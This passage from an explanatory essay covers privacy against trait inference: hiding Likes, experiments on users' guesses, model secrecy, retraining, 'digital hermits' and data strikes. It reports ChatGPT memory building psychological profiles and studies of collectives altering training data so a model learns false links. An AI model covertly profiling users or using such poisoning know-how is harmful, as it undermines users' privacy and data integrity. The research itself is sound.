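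Meta's promise to leave out conversations on sensitive subjects covers only adverts, not recommended posts. It presumably wouldn't cover a request for theatre tickets either, since that isn't a conversation about sexual orientation. The announcement mentions settings for adjusting adverts and feeds, but none for excluding conversations altogether. WhatsApp conversations affect a user's other Meta accounts only if the user has linked WhatsApp to them.

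The revised Facebook policy covers prompts, the assistant's answers and users' feedback (Naidu, 2025, *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*). It also covers what other people tell the assistant about a user. A friend who asks the assistant what to buy Daniel for his birthday may reveal something Daniel has carefully left out of his posts.

OpenAI now shows adverts in ChatGPT, and how much of a user's chats it uses to choose them seems to depend on the country and the user's settings. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's EU privacy policy distinguishes two kinds of advert on the Free and Go plans. Personalised adverts draw on earlier chats and require consent. Generic adverts use the current chat, location, time of day and device type, and for these OpenAI relies on its legitimate interests instead of consent. The policy also mentions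 a free version without adverts but with extra restrictions. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes adverts that follow the current conversation and ignore past chats and saved memories. *ChatGPT começa a exibir anúncios e usa histórico para personalização* (Teixeira, 2026) reports that in Brazil, ChatGPT uses the chat history to personalise adverts, which only adults see. OpenAI says it doesn't share personal data with advertisers.

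An assistant can also build a profile when no advertising is involved. ChatGPT's memory feature keeps notes about a user between conversations. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) describes a study of 2,050 such notes. The study found that the AI had initiated most of them and that they often contained psychological or personal information. The user may not see an inference until it appears in the list of notes.

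Rewriting text protects people less with an assistant than on a public page. A vaguer post can still be worth posting, but an assistant needs the details to give a useful answer. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together has to name the medicines.

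## Do users know what to hide, and does secrecy help the model-builder?

The theory of best responses and the count of seven or eight Likes both assume that users know what to hide. Without a tool that lists their evidence counterfactual, users have to guess, and several experiments have tested how well they guess.

### A guessing game with six answers

*Strategic Information Disclosure to Classification Algorithms* (Hagenbach and Salas, 2025) reports an experiment in which 970 people in the United States played against an algorithm. Each person first answered six questions: their gender, whether they were married or living with a partner, whether they had children, whether they listened to more than three hours of music a week, whether they preferred chocolate or vanilla ice cream, and whether they favoured nuclear power. In each of four rounds, they had one answer to protect and chose which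 of the six to show the algorithm. They could hide answers but not change them.

The algorithm was a naive Bayes classifier that had learned from about 500 other people's answers. If $t$ is the person's true answer to the protected question and $D$ is the set of answers they show, the algorithm gives the true answer a probability of

$$g=\frac{P(t)\prod_{i\in D}P(x_i\mid t)}{P(t)\prod_{i\in D}P(x_i\mid t)+P(\text{not }t)\prod_{i\in D}P(x_i\mid \text{not }t)}$$

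The naive Bayes model treats a hidden answer as no evidence either way, as Chen and colleagues' models do with a cloaked Like. Naive Bayes can count overlapping evidence twice, but these six answers overlap too little for that to matter much.

Players started each round with £3.20. They lost 20p for each answer they hid, plus £2 multiplied by $g$. As in the privacy game, players paid to hide answers and were penalised for exposure, but here the penalty grew smoothly instead of depending on a threshold.

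### Why an unmarried parent should mention the children

The best strategy always includes hiding the protected answer itself. Whether to hide anything else depends on whether the player's answers go together in the usual way. Hagenbach and Salas call players whose answers do *common* and other players *uncommon*. For marital status, the answer that matters is whether the player has children, so married parents and unmarried people without children are common, while unmarried parents and married people without children are uncommon.

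In the algorithm's training data, 47% of people were married, 47% had children, and the correlation between the two was 0.47, so about 72% of parents were married. The table's estimates of what two players would earn are based on these figures and ignore the other four answers, which make little difference.

| What the player hides | Married parent | Unmarried parent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £1.20 | £1.20 |
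| Marital status | £1.56 | £2.44 |
| Marital status and children | £1.86 | £1.74 |

Because children suggest a marriage, the married parent should hide them and the unmarried parent should show them. An algorithm given the children as input assigns "unmarried" a probability of only 28%, compared with 53% if it has no information. The unmarried parent's truthful disclosure therefore makes the algorithm's estimate less accurate.

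Daniel, the invented user from earlier, should hide *Wicked* because it counts towards the trait, but he should leave Shaq visible because Shaq counts against it. A user who hides everything that seems related to the trait would hide both.

### Explaining the algorithm made people play worse

Players chose the best strategy in 34% of rounds. The researchers told half of them only that the algorithm would use the answers they showed to deduce the protected one. They told the other half this and also that the algorithm had learned correlations from about 500 people's answers. They expected this explanation to help, but players who received it chose the best strategy in 30.8% of rounds, compared with 37.3% for those who didn't.

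| Protected answer | Other answer that matters | Best choice, without the explanation | Best choice, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream flavour | None | 50.1% | 36.5% |
| Hours of music | None | 42.6% | 31.6% |
| Marital status | Children | 34.4% | 32.1% |
| Nuclear power | Gender | 22.0% | 22.9% |

The whole loss comes from the first two rows, where players should have hidden only the protected answer. After hearing about correlations, they looked for some and hid answers that revealed nothing about it. The wording of the explanation may have made this worse. It used the example of whether women listen to more music than men, and the share of players who thought gender was the best clue to listening habits rose from 8% to 24%. But the explanation caused a similar loss for ice cream, which it didn't mention.

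About 80% of players knew that children were the best clue to marital status, with or without the explanation. Some also used the clue well. Without the explanation, 34% of uncommon players hid only their marital status, compared with 15% of common players, for whom that was a mistake. If 15% of people hide only the protected answer without thinking further, about 20% of uncommon players were deliberately misleading the algorithm.

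The link between nuclear power and gender is less obvious. Men are more likely to favour nuclear power, but only 26% of players picked gender as the best clue. Without the explanation, 48% of uncommon players made the best choice, compared with 8% of common players, although the two groups played in nearly the same way. Many people hid only the protected answer, which happened to be the best choice for uncommon players. With the explanation, more people realised that gender mattered and hid it, but they didn't learn which way it mattered. This helped common players and hurt uncommon ones, so the total barely changed.

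The 34% figure is a strict measure, since it counts any choice but the best one as a failure. Hiding one harmless answer costs a player about 20p, while revealing the protected answer, as players did in a fifth of the rounds, can cost four times as much or more. Still, a player who always hid only the protected answer would have made the best choice in 65% of cases, nearly twice as often as the real players did.

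Flagged Facebook users face a harder problem. They have hundreds of Likes instead of six answers, and most links between Likes and traits are hard to guess, like the link between nuclear power and gender, rather than obvious, like the one between marriage and children. But overthinking does them less harm. A man who hides forty Likes when six would do loses some personalisation but still escapes the flag, provided that the model-builder doesn't flag sparse profiles and he hasn't hidden too much evidence against the trait.

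The GDPR requires companies to tell people clearly how they process personal data, on the theory that informed people will manage their data well. A general statement that a model uses correlations meets part of that duty, but it made these players slightly worse at protecting themselves. A list of the particular Likes behind an inference would give them the information they lacked.

### Words, photos and friendships

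Players in that game had to work out which answers mattered, but they knew what most people are like. In *Human intuition as a defense against attribute inference* (Waniek, Suri and colleagues, 2023), participants worked with less familiar material. Each saw five examples of one kind of data, learned which fact to protect, and then chose three changes from a list of eight to make that fact harder for an algorithm to infer.

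| Data | Fact to protect | Possible changes | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Yelp review | The author's gender | Replace a word with a near-synonym | 150 |
| 16 Flickr photos | The country, out of 23 | Remove a photo | 149 |
| A network of 15 people | A friendship missing from the network | Add or remove another friendship | 110 |

In every list, four of the changes were among the most effective available and four among the least. Someone choosing at random would pick 1.5 effective changes on average, and three about one time in 14. Participants could earn up to 50 cents per example, depending on how well their choice worked, and they saw the best answer after each example.

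On average, users did about as well as random choice in all three tasks. Algorithms did far better, especially with the photos. There, the inference model simply combines a score from each photo, and an algorithm can find the photos that matter most.

This comparison partly reflects access to the model, since the participants had never seen it and had only five tries. But Facebook users haven't seen the platform's model either, so the human result is the relevant one for users without a tool. The task was also easier than it would be in real life, because the lists gave participants the eight candidates.

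Other participants tried to infer the hidden fact instead of protecting it, and the algorithms outperformed them too. For the reviews, the algorithm was right and the participants' most common answer was wrong in 34% of cases, while the reverse happened in 14%. People who can't tell what gives away an author's gender are unlikely to know which words to change.

Waniek, Magdy and Rahwan (2022) surveyed Twitter users in *Hiding opinions from machine learning*, the closest study to the work on Likes. They found that many wanted to keep at least some of their social, political or religious opinions private, but that users could not reliably identify which of their activities would reveal those opinions to an algorithm.

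### People do change what they click

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed 100 TikTok users in the United States, and about 60 said they tried to influence what the app would show them later. Some watched videos they didn't enjoy because they wanted more of that kind. A few hid an interest from the app entirely. One hiker followed no hiking accounts and wrote that "tiktok doesn't know i have an interest in it". About 30 said they would behave differently if TikTok had a private mode that didn't affect recommendations, and ten of those would watch things they currently avoid.

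When asked what they would watch to get more sports videos, most people chose clips about beard-cutting and weight loss. More than half explained such choices by what men and women traditionally like. These are guesses about correlations that nobody checked against TikTok's algorithm. A stereotype might lead Daniel to *Wicked*, but it wouldn't help him identify a page that is revealing for no obvious reason.

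The survey relies on what people said about themselves, but in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) observed how 750 people used a music player they had built. Participants who read that the algorithm relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who read that it relied mainly on listening time. Participants also behaved differently when they expected personal recommendations at the end, which suggests that they weren't only trying to please the researchers.

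An explanation changed people's behaviour sensibly here but made them worse at hiding answers in the other experiment, probably because the two tasks require different knowledge. A listener who wants better songs needs to know which button counts and what they themselves like, but to hide a trait, Daniel needs to know what other people with the trait like.

Most of these users also wanted the algorithm to understand them better. *Recommending to Strategic Users* assumes that the platform and its users want the same thing, and predicts that members of a minority may skip popular content they enjoy so that their distinctive tastes stand out. An openly gay man who wants more drag shows in his feed might do this, making his Likes even stronger evidence of the trait. Daniel needs to make his distinctive tastes harder to detect.

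### What secrecy does for the model-builder

If people hide so badly when they can't see the model, keeping it secret seems like an easy way to counter hiding. How much secrecy helps depends on how hard it is to hide and on what the model-builder wants.

Keeping the weights secret doesn't help the model-builder if hiding Likes has no downside for users and the model doesn't flag empty profiles, because users can hide every Like. If hiding does have a downside, secrecy helps, because users who don't know the weights have to hide more Likes to be sure of including the right ones, and some will give up.

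But a model-builder who cares about accuracy may not want users to stop hiding Likes. In the earlier estimate, the model classified more men correctly when everyone hid up to five Likes than when nobody hid any, because the straight men it flags can usually avoid the flag by hiding fewer Likes than the gay men it flags. That gain depends on users knowing which Likes to hide, so publishing the weights could make this model more accurate. An advertiser who pays for each flagged man might welcome this, but a government trying to find as many gay men as possible would miss more of them.

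Classifiers are also hard to keep secret. Hardt and colleagues wrote that "Secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem", since outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) cites a German campaign that collected people's records to work out how the credit-scoring company SCHUFA calculates its scores.

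They then ask what happens when people have learned a secret rule almost correctly. In the earlier example, the school asks for 150 books, knowing that families who already own 100 will buy the rest. Suppose the school keeps the number secret and families conclude from their neighbours' results that it is 148. Families with 100 to 147 books buy enough to reach 148, and the school turns them all away, along with the families who had 148 or 149 and thought they were safe. An error of two books has cost the school every deserving family with fewer than 150. Ghalme and colleagues call the increase in the decision-maker's error the *price of opacity*. If $f$ is the real classifier and $\hat f$ is what people believe it to be, the price is

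$$\text{err}(f,\hat f)-\text{err}(f,f)$$

where the second term is the error when people know the rule. The price can be negative, since a mistaken belief sometimes keeps the wrong people out, but on a large set of loan requests it could be substantial. Opacity also did more harm to applicants with few social connections, who had fewer other people's results to learn from.

The same thing can happen with Likes. Suppose a model-builder lowers the threshold from 3 to 2 because it expects users to hide two Likes worth 0.5 each. It expects a man who scores 2.5 to hide one Like and avoid being flagged. If he thinks the threshold is still 3, he hides nothing and the model flags him. When the trait is rare, most men in his position are straight, so keeping the new threshold secret adds mostly false positives.

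Facebook users would find it harder than loan applicants to learn the rule, because a bank tells applicants whether they got the loan, but a platform doesn't tell Daniel whether it has flagged him. He can still learn something from the 2013 study, which listed the Likes that were most predictive, because a model trained on other people's data may put large weights on the same pages.

### Telling people part of the rule

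A decision-maker can also reveal only some information about its classifier. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies a decision-maker who announces a set of possible classifiers that includes the real one. People start with the same beliefs about which classifiers are likely and rule out any that aren't in the announced set. They then choose the change to their features that gives them the best odds of a favorable classification after subtracting its cost.

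One of the paper's examples, with its scale multiplied by 100, works like an exam. Before any cramming, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 200, and people deserve to pass if they score at least 190. Passing is worth the effort of raising a score by up to 100 points. If the examiner publishes the pass mark, the best mark to set is 200. But everyone above 100 then crams to reach 200, including those between 100 and 190 who don't deserve to pass, so the examiner is right about only 55% of people.

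Now suppose the examiner says only that the pass mark is either 180 or 200, and people think 180 is nine times as likely. Someone at 150 can reach 180 at a cost of 0.3 and expects a 90% chance of passing. Reaching 200 would cost another 0.2 and add only 10%, so they stop at 180 and fail, because the real mark is 200. Someone at 195 can gain the extra 10% with five more points, at a cost of 0.05. They do so and pass, and the examiner is now right about everyone.

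Cohen and colleagues assume that people want a favourable label, but the same mathematics covers a user who wants to avoid a label, if "not flagged" counts as the favourable one. The example suggests how a model-builder could help false positives to hide without knowing who they are. If a single announcement leaves two thresholds possible, men just above the stricter one hide one more Like to be safe, while men far above it hide just enough for the more lenient one and stay flagged. If the first group is mostly straight and the second mostly gay, the model becomes more accurate.

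Other assumptions fit Daniel's case less well. In the example, people know exactly how to move their score and are unsure only about the pass mark, whereas Daniel doesn't know the weights. The result also depends on people being 90% confident of something false, and on the stakes being modest. If passing were worth a little over twice as much, the extra 10% chance of passing would be worth the extra 0.2, and everyone who tried at all would go all the way to 200. A man who could go to prison if the model flags him would do the same. Even without these problems, finding the best information to release is NP-hard when people's beliefs can take any form, as Cohen and colleagues prove.

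Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, assume more cautious people, who change their data only if the change will work under every classifier in the announced set. In their example, a firm says its coding interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms, without saying which. Candidates who are good at one have to learn the other to be safe, and if that takes too much effort, they don't prepare at all. Similarly, a platform might say that its model uses either Likes for musicals or Likes for cosmetics. A straight man with one stray Like for a musical can hide it and be safe in both cases, while Daniel has to hide Likes of both kinds.

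Hikri and Rosenfeld designed artificial data to show how people's uncertainty about a classifier can make it more accurate. Accuracy was 88.4% when people knew the classifier, 94.5% when they knew only that it was one of two, and 99.2% when it was one of three. In their experiments, the best results usually came from an intermediate amount of uncertainty rather than complete secrecy.

Caution is a plausible assumption for someone with a dangerous secret, but this version of it implies that a person who can't guarantee his safety hides nothing, when in reality he would probably hide whatever he could. Both papers also assume that people work out their best response exactly, but most players in the game with six answers failed to do so against one simple algorithm, let alone a set of possible ones.

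### Secret rules that change

A fixed rule is hard to keep secret for long, but Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, find that secrecy can backfire even when the decision-maker keeps updating the rule. In their model, people arrive one at a time and can't see the current classifier, but they know the previous ones. They respond to a weighted average of those, in which each classifier counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one after it, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1.

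Suppose a college has for many years accepted only applicants who send a portfolio. It discovers its mistake and now accepts only those who send an essay. Qualified applicants could send either one. If the college announces the change, they send essays and get in. If it doesn't, they keep sending portfolios and getting rejected until the new rule outweighs the old one in the applicants' memory. With $\gamma=0.9$, that takes seven rounds.

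Shao and colleagues prove that in the worst case, secrecy can multiply the number of mistakes by about $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. In other cases the factor is $k_{\text{in}}$, the largest number of different records that people can make look the same. This happens because people who are unsure of the rule may change their records even when it doesn't help them, so the decision-maker can't tell what a rejected person's original record was. Hiding Likes makes $k_{\text{in}}$ very large, since an empty profile in the 2013 data could have come from 55,815 different originals even if nobody hid more than one Like. But these factors are limits for specially constructed cases, so a platform with a secret model wouldn't necessarily make tens of thousands of times as many mistakes.

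As before, wanting to avoid a label instead of wanting to get one makes no difference to the proof. The other assumptions are a bigger obstacle:

- The decision-maker learns each person's correct class after every decision. A bank eventually finds out who repays a loan, but a platform may never find out whether Daniel is gay.
- Some classifier makes no mistakes at all once people respond to it. The models based on Likes make far too many mistakes for that.
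- People know the past classifiers. Universities often publish old cutoff scores, but Facebook's users have not seen the weights of any earlier model, so they have no old rule to follow.

For secrecy, it matters most whether the model-builder can discover its mistakes. A college that rejects good applicants because they followed last year's rule can notice the mistake and publish the new rule. A platform that labels straight men as gay because they didn't know which Likes to hide has no similar way to find out, and may go on believing that secrecy works.

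## What happens when many users hide and the model keeps learning?

In Chen and colleagues' study, flagged users had to hide seven or eight Likes on average, but that figure is for one person hiding from a model that is not retrained afterward. A real platform retrains on fresh data, and many users would probably adopt a working cloaking tool at the same time.

### Hiding from inference and hiding from training

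A model-builder uses Likes to train the model and then, in inference, to score each user. A platform could leave a cloaked Like out of inference but still train on it.

Hiding a Like lowers the user's own score only if it is hidden from inference. If Daniel, the invented user, hid his Like for *Wicked* from training alone, the model would still count it when scoring him. Its weights would hardly change, because he has never stated his orientation, so the model-builder can't use him to learn which pages gay men Like. At most, his Likes help the computer find pages that people tend to Like together.

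The model learns its weights from men who state their orientation and leave their Likes visible, and it needs only a small minority of men to do so. Suppose again that 10% of gay men and 1% of straight men Like *Wicked*, and that a platform has 100 million male users, 4.6 million of them gay. If only 1% of the men share both their orientation and their Likes, the platform still has data on about 46,000 gay men. Its estimate of the 10% figure will typically be off by about 0.14 percentage points. With data on only 46 gay men, it would typically be off by 4.4 points.

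The platform can then apply the weight to the other 99%, including Daniel. This works as long as the men who share their orientation resemble the men who don't. If men who keep it private Like different things, the model will be less accurate for them, and the platform may have no way of finding out.

### When many people hide from a top-10% rule

Chen and colleagues flag the top 10% of users, so the cutoff depends on everyone's scores. In an invented example with 20 men, the model flags the two with the highest scores. Each Like that points to the trait has a weight of 0.5, and the 15 men not in the table all score below 1.5.

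| Who hides | Adam | Ben | Carl | Dev | Eli | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 | Adam, Ben |
| Adam hides 4 Likes | 2.2 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 | Ben, Carl |
| Adam hides 4, Ben hides 2 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 | Carl, Ben |
| Adam hides 5, Ben hides 3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 | Carl, Dev |

If Adam hides four Likes, he is no longer flagged, and Carl takes his place. Hiding two Likes would keep Ben from being flagged if he were the only one hiding, but when Adam hides too, Ben still ranks second. Both avoid being flagged only if each hides one more Like. By then the cutoff has fallen from 2.5 to 1.9, and Carl and Dev have a reason to start hiding. A cloaking tool therefore tells each user to hide too few Likes if many flagged users follow its advice at the same time.

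Hiding also leaves other people worse off. In the earlier estimate for 1,000 men, the model flags about 32 gay and 68 straight men. If all 100 hide enough Likes to drop well down the ranking, the model flags the next 100 men instead. Under the same bell-curve assumption, about 8 of those are gay and 92 are straight. The advertiser then reaches far fewer gay men, and about 92 straight men are flagged only because others hid.

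### Leakage that grows with other people's data

*Digital Hermits*, by Miklos-Thal and colleagues, models a firm that learns about one user from others. Users deal with the firm one at a time. Each user has a sensitive fact, such as sexual orientation, and a harmless one, such as a favourite flower. Each fact has two equally common values. The user can share nothing, only the harmless fact, or both. The model leaves out the option of sharing only the sensitive fact, because anyone willing to do that would gain by sharing the harmless one too.

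The two facts go together with a correlation of either $+r$ or $-r$, and at first the firm has no idea which. It might be that gay people are more likely to prefer roses, or less likely. Only users who share both facts help the firm to find out. If $\hat\rho$ is the firm's estimate of the correlation after $n$ such users, the leakage is

$$L(n)=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\rho^{\,2}\big]$$

This is the proportion by which knowing the innocuous fact reduces the firm's average squared error in estimating the sensitive one. It is 0 if the innocuous fact reveals nothing and would be 1 if it revealed everything.

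When $r=0.6$, 80% of users have facts that match (both high or both low) if the correlation is positive, and 20% do if it is negative. Before anyone shares, the firm's estimate of the correlation is 0. If the first user shares both facts and they match, the firm is 80% sure that the correlation is +0.6, so its estimate becomes 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36. If they don't match, the estimate becomes −0.36. Leakage is 0.36² ≈ 0.13 in either case.

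The second user's facts point the same way as the first user's 68% of the time, which moves the estimate to 0.53 in that direction. Otherwise the two users' facts cancel out and the estimate returns to 0. Leakage is now 0.68 × 0.53², or about 0.19. Each further user adds less, and leakage approaches but never exceeds $r^2=0.36$. A firm that knows the correlation exactly can guess the sensitive fact correctly 80% of the time instead of 50%.

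Leakage rises so fast here because the firm only has to choose between two possible correlations. A model with weights for 55,814 pages has much more to learn, so it needs data from far more users.

Average leakage can also be low even when a few people are harmed a lot. With the figures above for *Wicked* and a base rate of 4.6%, the correlation between Liking it and being gay is about 0.16, so leakage can't exceed about 0.025. Most men aren't harmed, because they don't Like the page. But for the few who do, including Daniel, the estimated chance of being gay rises from 4.6% to 33%.

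### Why users share everything or nothing

The firm rewards users for sharing. Let $p_X$ be the reward for the innocuous fact and $p_Y$ the reward for the sensitive one. These could be payments, or benefits such as a better service. Let $v$ be how much the user values keeping the sensitive fact private. The user's three choices are worth

$$\text{both: } p_X+p_Y-v \qquad \text{innocuous only: } p_X-vL \qquad \text{nothing: } 0$$

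As leakage $L$ rises, sharing only the innocuous fact becomes less attractive, while the values of sharing both facts and sharing nothing stay the same. Suppose the reward is 1 for the innocuous fact and 0.75 for the sensitive one. Someone with $v=1$ starts out sharing only the innocuous fact, because that is worth 1 and sharing both is worth 0.75. Once leakage reaches 0.36, sharing only the innocuous fact is worth 0.64, so this person shares both. Someone with $v=4$ also starts out sharing only the innocuous fact, but at a leakage of 0.36 that choice is worth −0.44, so this person shares nothing and becomes what the paper calls a digital hermit.

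The table applies the paper's formulas to these rewards, with $r=0.6$ and users' values of $v$ spread evenly from 0 to 6.

| Earlier users who shared both facts | Leakage | Share both | Share only the innocuous fact | Share nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.13 | 14.4% | 85.6% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 15.4% | 72.0% | 12.6% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 19.0% | 29.8% | 51.2% |
| No limit | 0.36 | 19.5% | 26.8% | 53.7% |

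The firm can raise its reward for sharing the innocuous fact to win people back, but Miklos-Thal and colleagues prove that this doesn't stop the growth in hermits. If the firm considers only its current profit, it raises that reward from 0.56 to 0.68 as leakage rises from 0.13 to 0.36. The proportion of people who share nothing still grows from 27% to 69%.

The evidence that more people will share everything is weaker. When the firm considers only its current profit, the proportion who share both facts stays at 8.3% throughout. It rises only if the firm also considers future profits, and this result comes from simulation rather than proof.

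The model also assumes that every user knows how accurately the firm can currently infer the sensitive fact. Most players in the game with six answers couldn't work out what an algorithm would learn from the answers they showed, so real users may be slow to react as leakage rises, and many would keep sharing innocuous data without realising what it reveals.

Another assumption is that how much users value privacy doesn't depend on what their sensitive fact is. This fits political allegiance before an election, when nobody knows which side it will be dangerous to have supported. Under this assumption, the firm learns nothing from a user's silence, so unravelling can't happen. The assumption is unrealistic for Daniel, because a gay man in a country that outlaws homosexuality has much more to hide than a straight man. If gay men become hermits more often than straight men, being a hermit is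 evidence that a man is gay.

In the *Marketing Science* version of their paper, Miklós-Thal, Goldfarb and colleagues (2024) suggest that recent privacy policies may be misplaced because they give people control over data rather than over inferences. If Daniel deletes his own record, the firm still has the correlation it learned from other people.

### Why a firm might choose to learn slowly

In this model, learning that an innocuous fact correlates with a sensitive one makes the firm poorer. Before the firm learns this, users lose nothing by sharing the innocuous fact, so the firm gets it from all of them for free. Afterward, sharing the fact reveals something sensitive, so the firm has to pay for it, and some users refuse any price the firm is willing to offer.

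The loss can be large. Suppose that predicting one fact perfectly is worth 1 to the firm, $r=0.6$, and $v$ again ranges from 0 to 6. The paper's formulas give a profit of 1.04 per user when leakage is 0. Profit per user falls to 0.45 after a single user has shared both facts, and eventually to 0.24.

A firm that cares about future profits therefore offers less for the sensitive fact than one that cares only about today's. As a result, fewer people share both facts, and the firm learns more slowly. A very patient firm may offer nothing for the sensitive fact, in which case no one shares both and the firm never learns the correlation.

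This gives a company a selfish reason to protect privacy, but it probably doesn't restrain a platform such as Facebook. The firm gains by learning slowly only if users notice the leakage and demand more in return. Facebook users have had no such deal, and researchers using volunteers' data published many of the correlations in 2013. A firm with competitors also can't be sure that they will learn slowly.

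### Retraining on the data that people still show

When people respond to a model, they change the data that will train the next one. Researchers call this performative prediction. The simplest way to handle it is to keep retraining on whatever data the last model produced. Anagnostides and colleagues describe a 2020 result by Perdomo and others that this process settles down if people react weakly enough to the model, but may not if they react strongly.

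Suppose a page would have a weight of 1 if nobody hid it. The more weight the model puts on the page, the more people with the trait hide it, and the less informative it becomes. If the current weight is $w$, retraining gives

$$w_{\text{next}}=1-s\,w$$

where $s$ measures how strongly people react. With $s=0.5$, the weight goes from 1 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.625, and settles at about 0.67. With $s=1$, it goes from 1 to 0, back to 1, and so on forever. When the weight is high, people hide the Like and it stops being informative. When the weight is 0, they stop hiding it and it becomes informative again.

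A weight that settles is not necessarily the best one to commit to, as in Frankel and Kartik's illustration.

With $s=1$ there is still a stable weight, 0.5, which is easy to calculate in this example, but retraining never reaches it. For models with many weights, Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a stable model becomes computationally hard almost as soon as people's reactions are too strong to guarantee that retraining settles. The problem is then as hard as finding an equilibrium of a general game, for which researchers believe no fast method exists. The model-builder can dampen the reactions by penalising large weights more heavily, but a heavy penalty may also rule out the useful models.

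For sensitive traits, $s$ is probably small. Retraining adapts the model to hiding only if the people who hide are also in the training data, labeled with their trait. Most people who hide a trait haven't stated it, so they can cloak Likes for years without changing the model's weights. This makes Chen and colleagues' assumption of a fixed model more realistic than it looks.

This changes if openly gay men start hiding too, for example because a platform turns cloaking on by default and leaves cloaked Likes out of training. The weight on *Wicked* falls, but retraining can shift some of it to pages that the same men still show. Suppose the weight on Mac Cosmetics rises from 1.1 to 1.4. Daniel's score, which he had lowered to 1.1 by hiding *Wicked*, rises to 1.4, and the model flags him again.

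### Populations that copy what works

Users and firms can copy whatever seems to work for others instead of calculating a best response. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models this with banks and loan applicants. A strategy spreads when it earns more than average. Banks can be moderate or strict. Good applicants, who would repay, can leave their application alone or pay to strengthen it. Bad applicants can fake a better application cheaply or pay more to become creditworthy.

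If half the applicants are good, every starting point the researchers tried led to strict banks. Good applicants then spend resources on improvements they shouldn't need, and bad ones fake without success. If 85% are good and repaid loans are profitable enough, banks can also end up moderate and lend to everyone, including the fakers, which is the worst outcome for the banks. This happened from 30% of starting points when banks and applicants adapted at the same speed, and from 52% when banks adapted five times faster.

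Quick adaptation hurts the banks. Moderate banks do well at first because strict banks turn away the many good applicants who haven't yet strengthened their applications. If banks copy one another quickly, nearly all become moderate before good applicants adapt. Those applicants then have no reason to strengthen their applications, so a bank that turned strict would lose them.

This seems to conflict with Zrnic and colleagues, who found that neither side does worse in logistic regression when the model-builder updates faster and users lead. Couto and colleagues suggest this may be because they model many competing institutions instead of one. A platform that runs its own inference model is closer to the single-institution case.

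When strict banks also tell rejected applicants how to improve, some starting points lead to cycles. Bad applicants fake when most banks are moderate, so banks become stricter. Applicants then improve honestly, and banks relax again. Something similar could happen with Likes. If many people hid them, platforms might rely more on location or friendships. Users would then have less reason to hide Likes, and Likes would become informative again.

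Copying other people is less useful for hiding a trait than for getting a loan. A bank wants much the same from every applicant, but which Likes Daniel should hide depends on which ones he has. In the game with six answers, married parents did best by hiding that they had children, and unmarried parents did best by showing it. Daniel also can't see which of his friends the model has stopped flagging, so he doesn't know whom to copy.

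### How many people would have to withhold data?

Users who act together can also try to damage the model. *Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) simulates users withdrawing their data from a recommender system, which suggests films or products. The strikers delete their accounts and continue as guests, while everyone else gets recommendations from a model trained without the strikers' data. Strikes of moderate size reduced accuracy to the level of the best systems of 1999. Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* puts the number of strikers needed for this drop at 30% of Netflix users, or about 55 million people.

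A 30% strike would be a huge campaign. Vincent and colleagues cite surveys in Europe and the United States in which 28% to 35% of consumers had at some point boycotted a product or deliberately bought one for political reasons. The strike would need about as many people, all acting against one company at once.

If users each hid only a few Likes, the effect would not be the same. Vincent and colleagues mention earlier research in which users removed part of their history and their recommendations stayed as good or improved. So cloaking seven Likes may do little harm to a user's recommendations, but it also puts little pressure on the platform.

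A strike that ruins film recommendations might not stop a platform from inferring traits. In the example of 100 million men, the platform learned from 46,000 gay men who shared everything. If 30% of them withdrew, the typical error in its estimate for *Wicked* would rise only from 0.14 to 0.17 points.

*Data Leverage* (2020) points out that a strike can do more if the right people take part. For *Wicked* to stop being informative about sexual orientation, nine in ten of the openly gay men who Like it would have to hide that Like from training, leaving it as common among gay men as among straight men. That is only about four in every 1,000 men, but they would have to do the same for every other page that suggests a man is gay. Openly gay men also have the least to gain from hiding these Likes.

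Groups need fewer members if they alter data instead of withholding it. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) tested altering data on nearly 30,000 freelancers' CVs, which a model tagged with skills. The model learned a false link almost perfectly from fewer than 100 altered CVs when group members could change both the CV and its tags, and from a few hundred when they could change only the CV.

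The same 2023 paper analyses how a group can make a model ignore a feature. If the model is the best possible for the data it receives, the share of the population needed is at most

$$\alpha^*\le\frac{\tau}{\tfrac12(1-S)+\tau}$$

Here $S$ is the share of people for whom the group wants the model to ignore the feature, and $\tau$ is how much knowing the feature changes the chance of the trait, on average. If $\tau$ is one percentage point and $S$ is 90%, a group of 17% of the population is large enough.

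The method requires members to keep their features but change their labels, reporting the trait value that would be most likely if nobody knew the feature. To make a model ignore *Wicked*, openly gay men who Like it would have to say on their profiles that they are straight. Few would agree to that, and men such as Daniel, who don't state their orientation, have no label to change.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, simulated a car-rating platform with a million users. About 3% of users could stop the platform from rating certain SUVs "Excellent" by submitting false ratings together, and just under 5% could make it rate them "Poor". The researchers assume that group members resemble everyone else, but note that real members probably wouldn't. People who join a group to protect a sensitive trait are even less likely to be typical.

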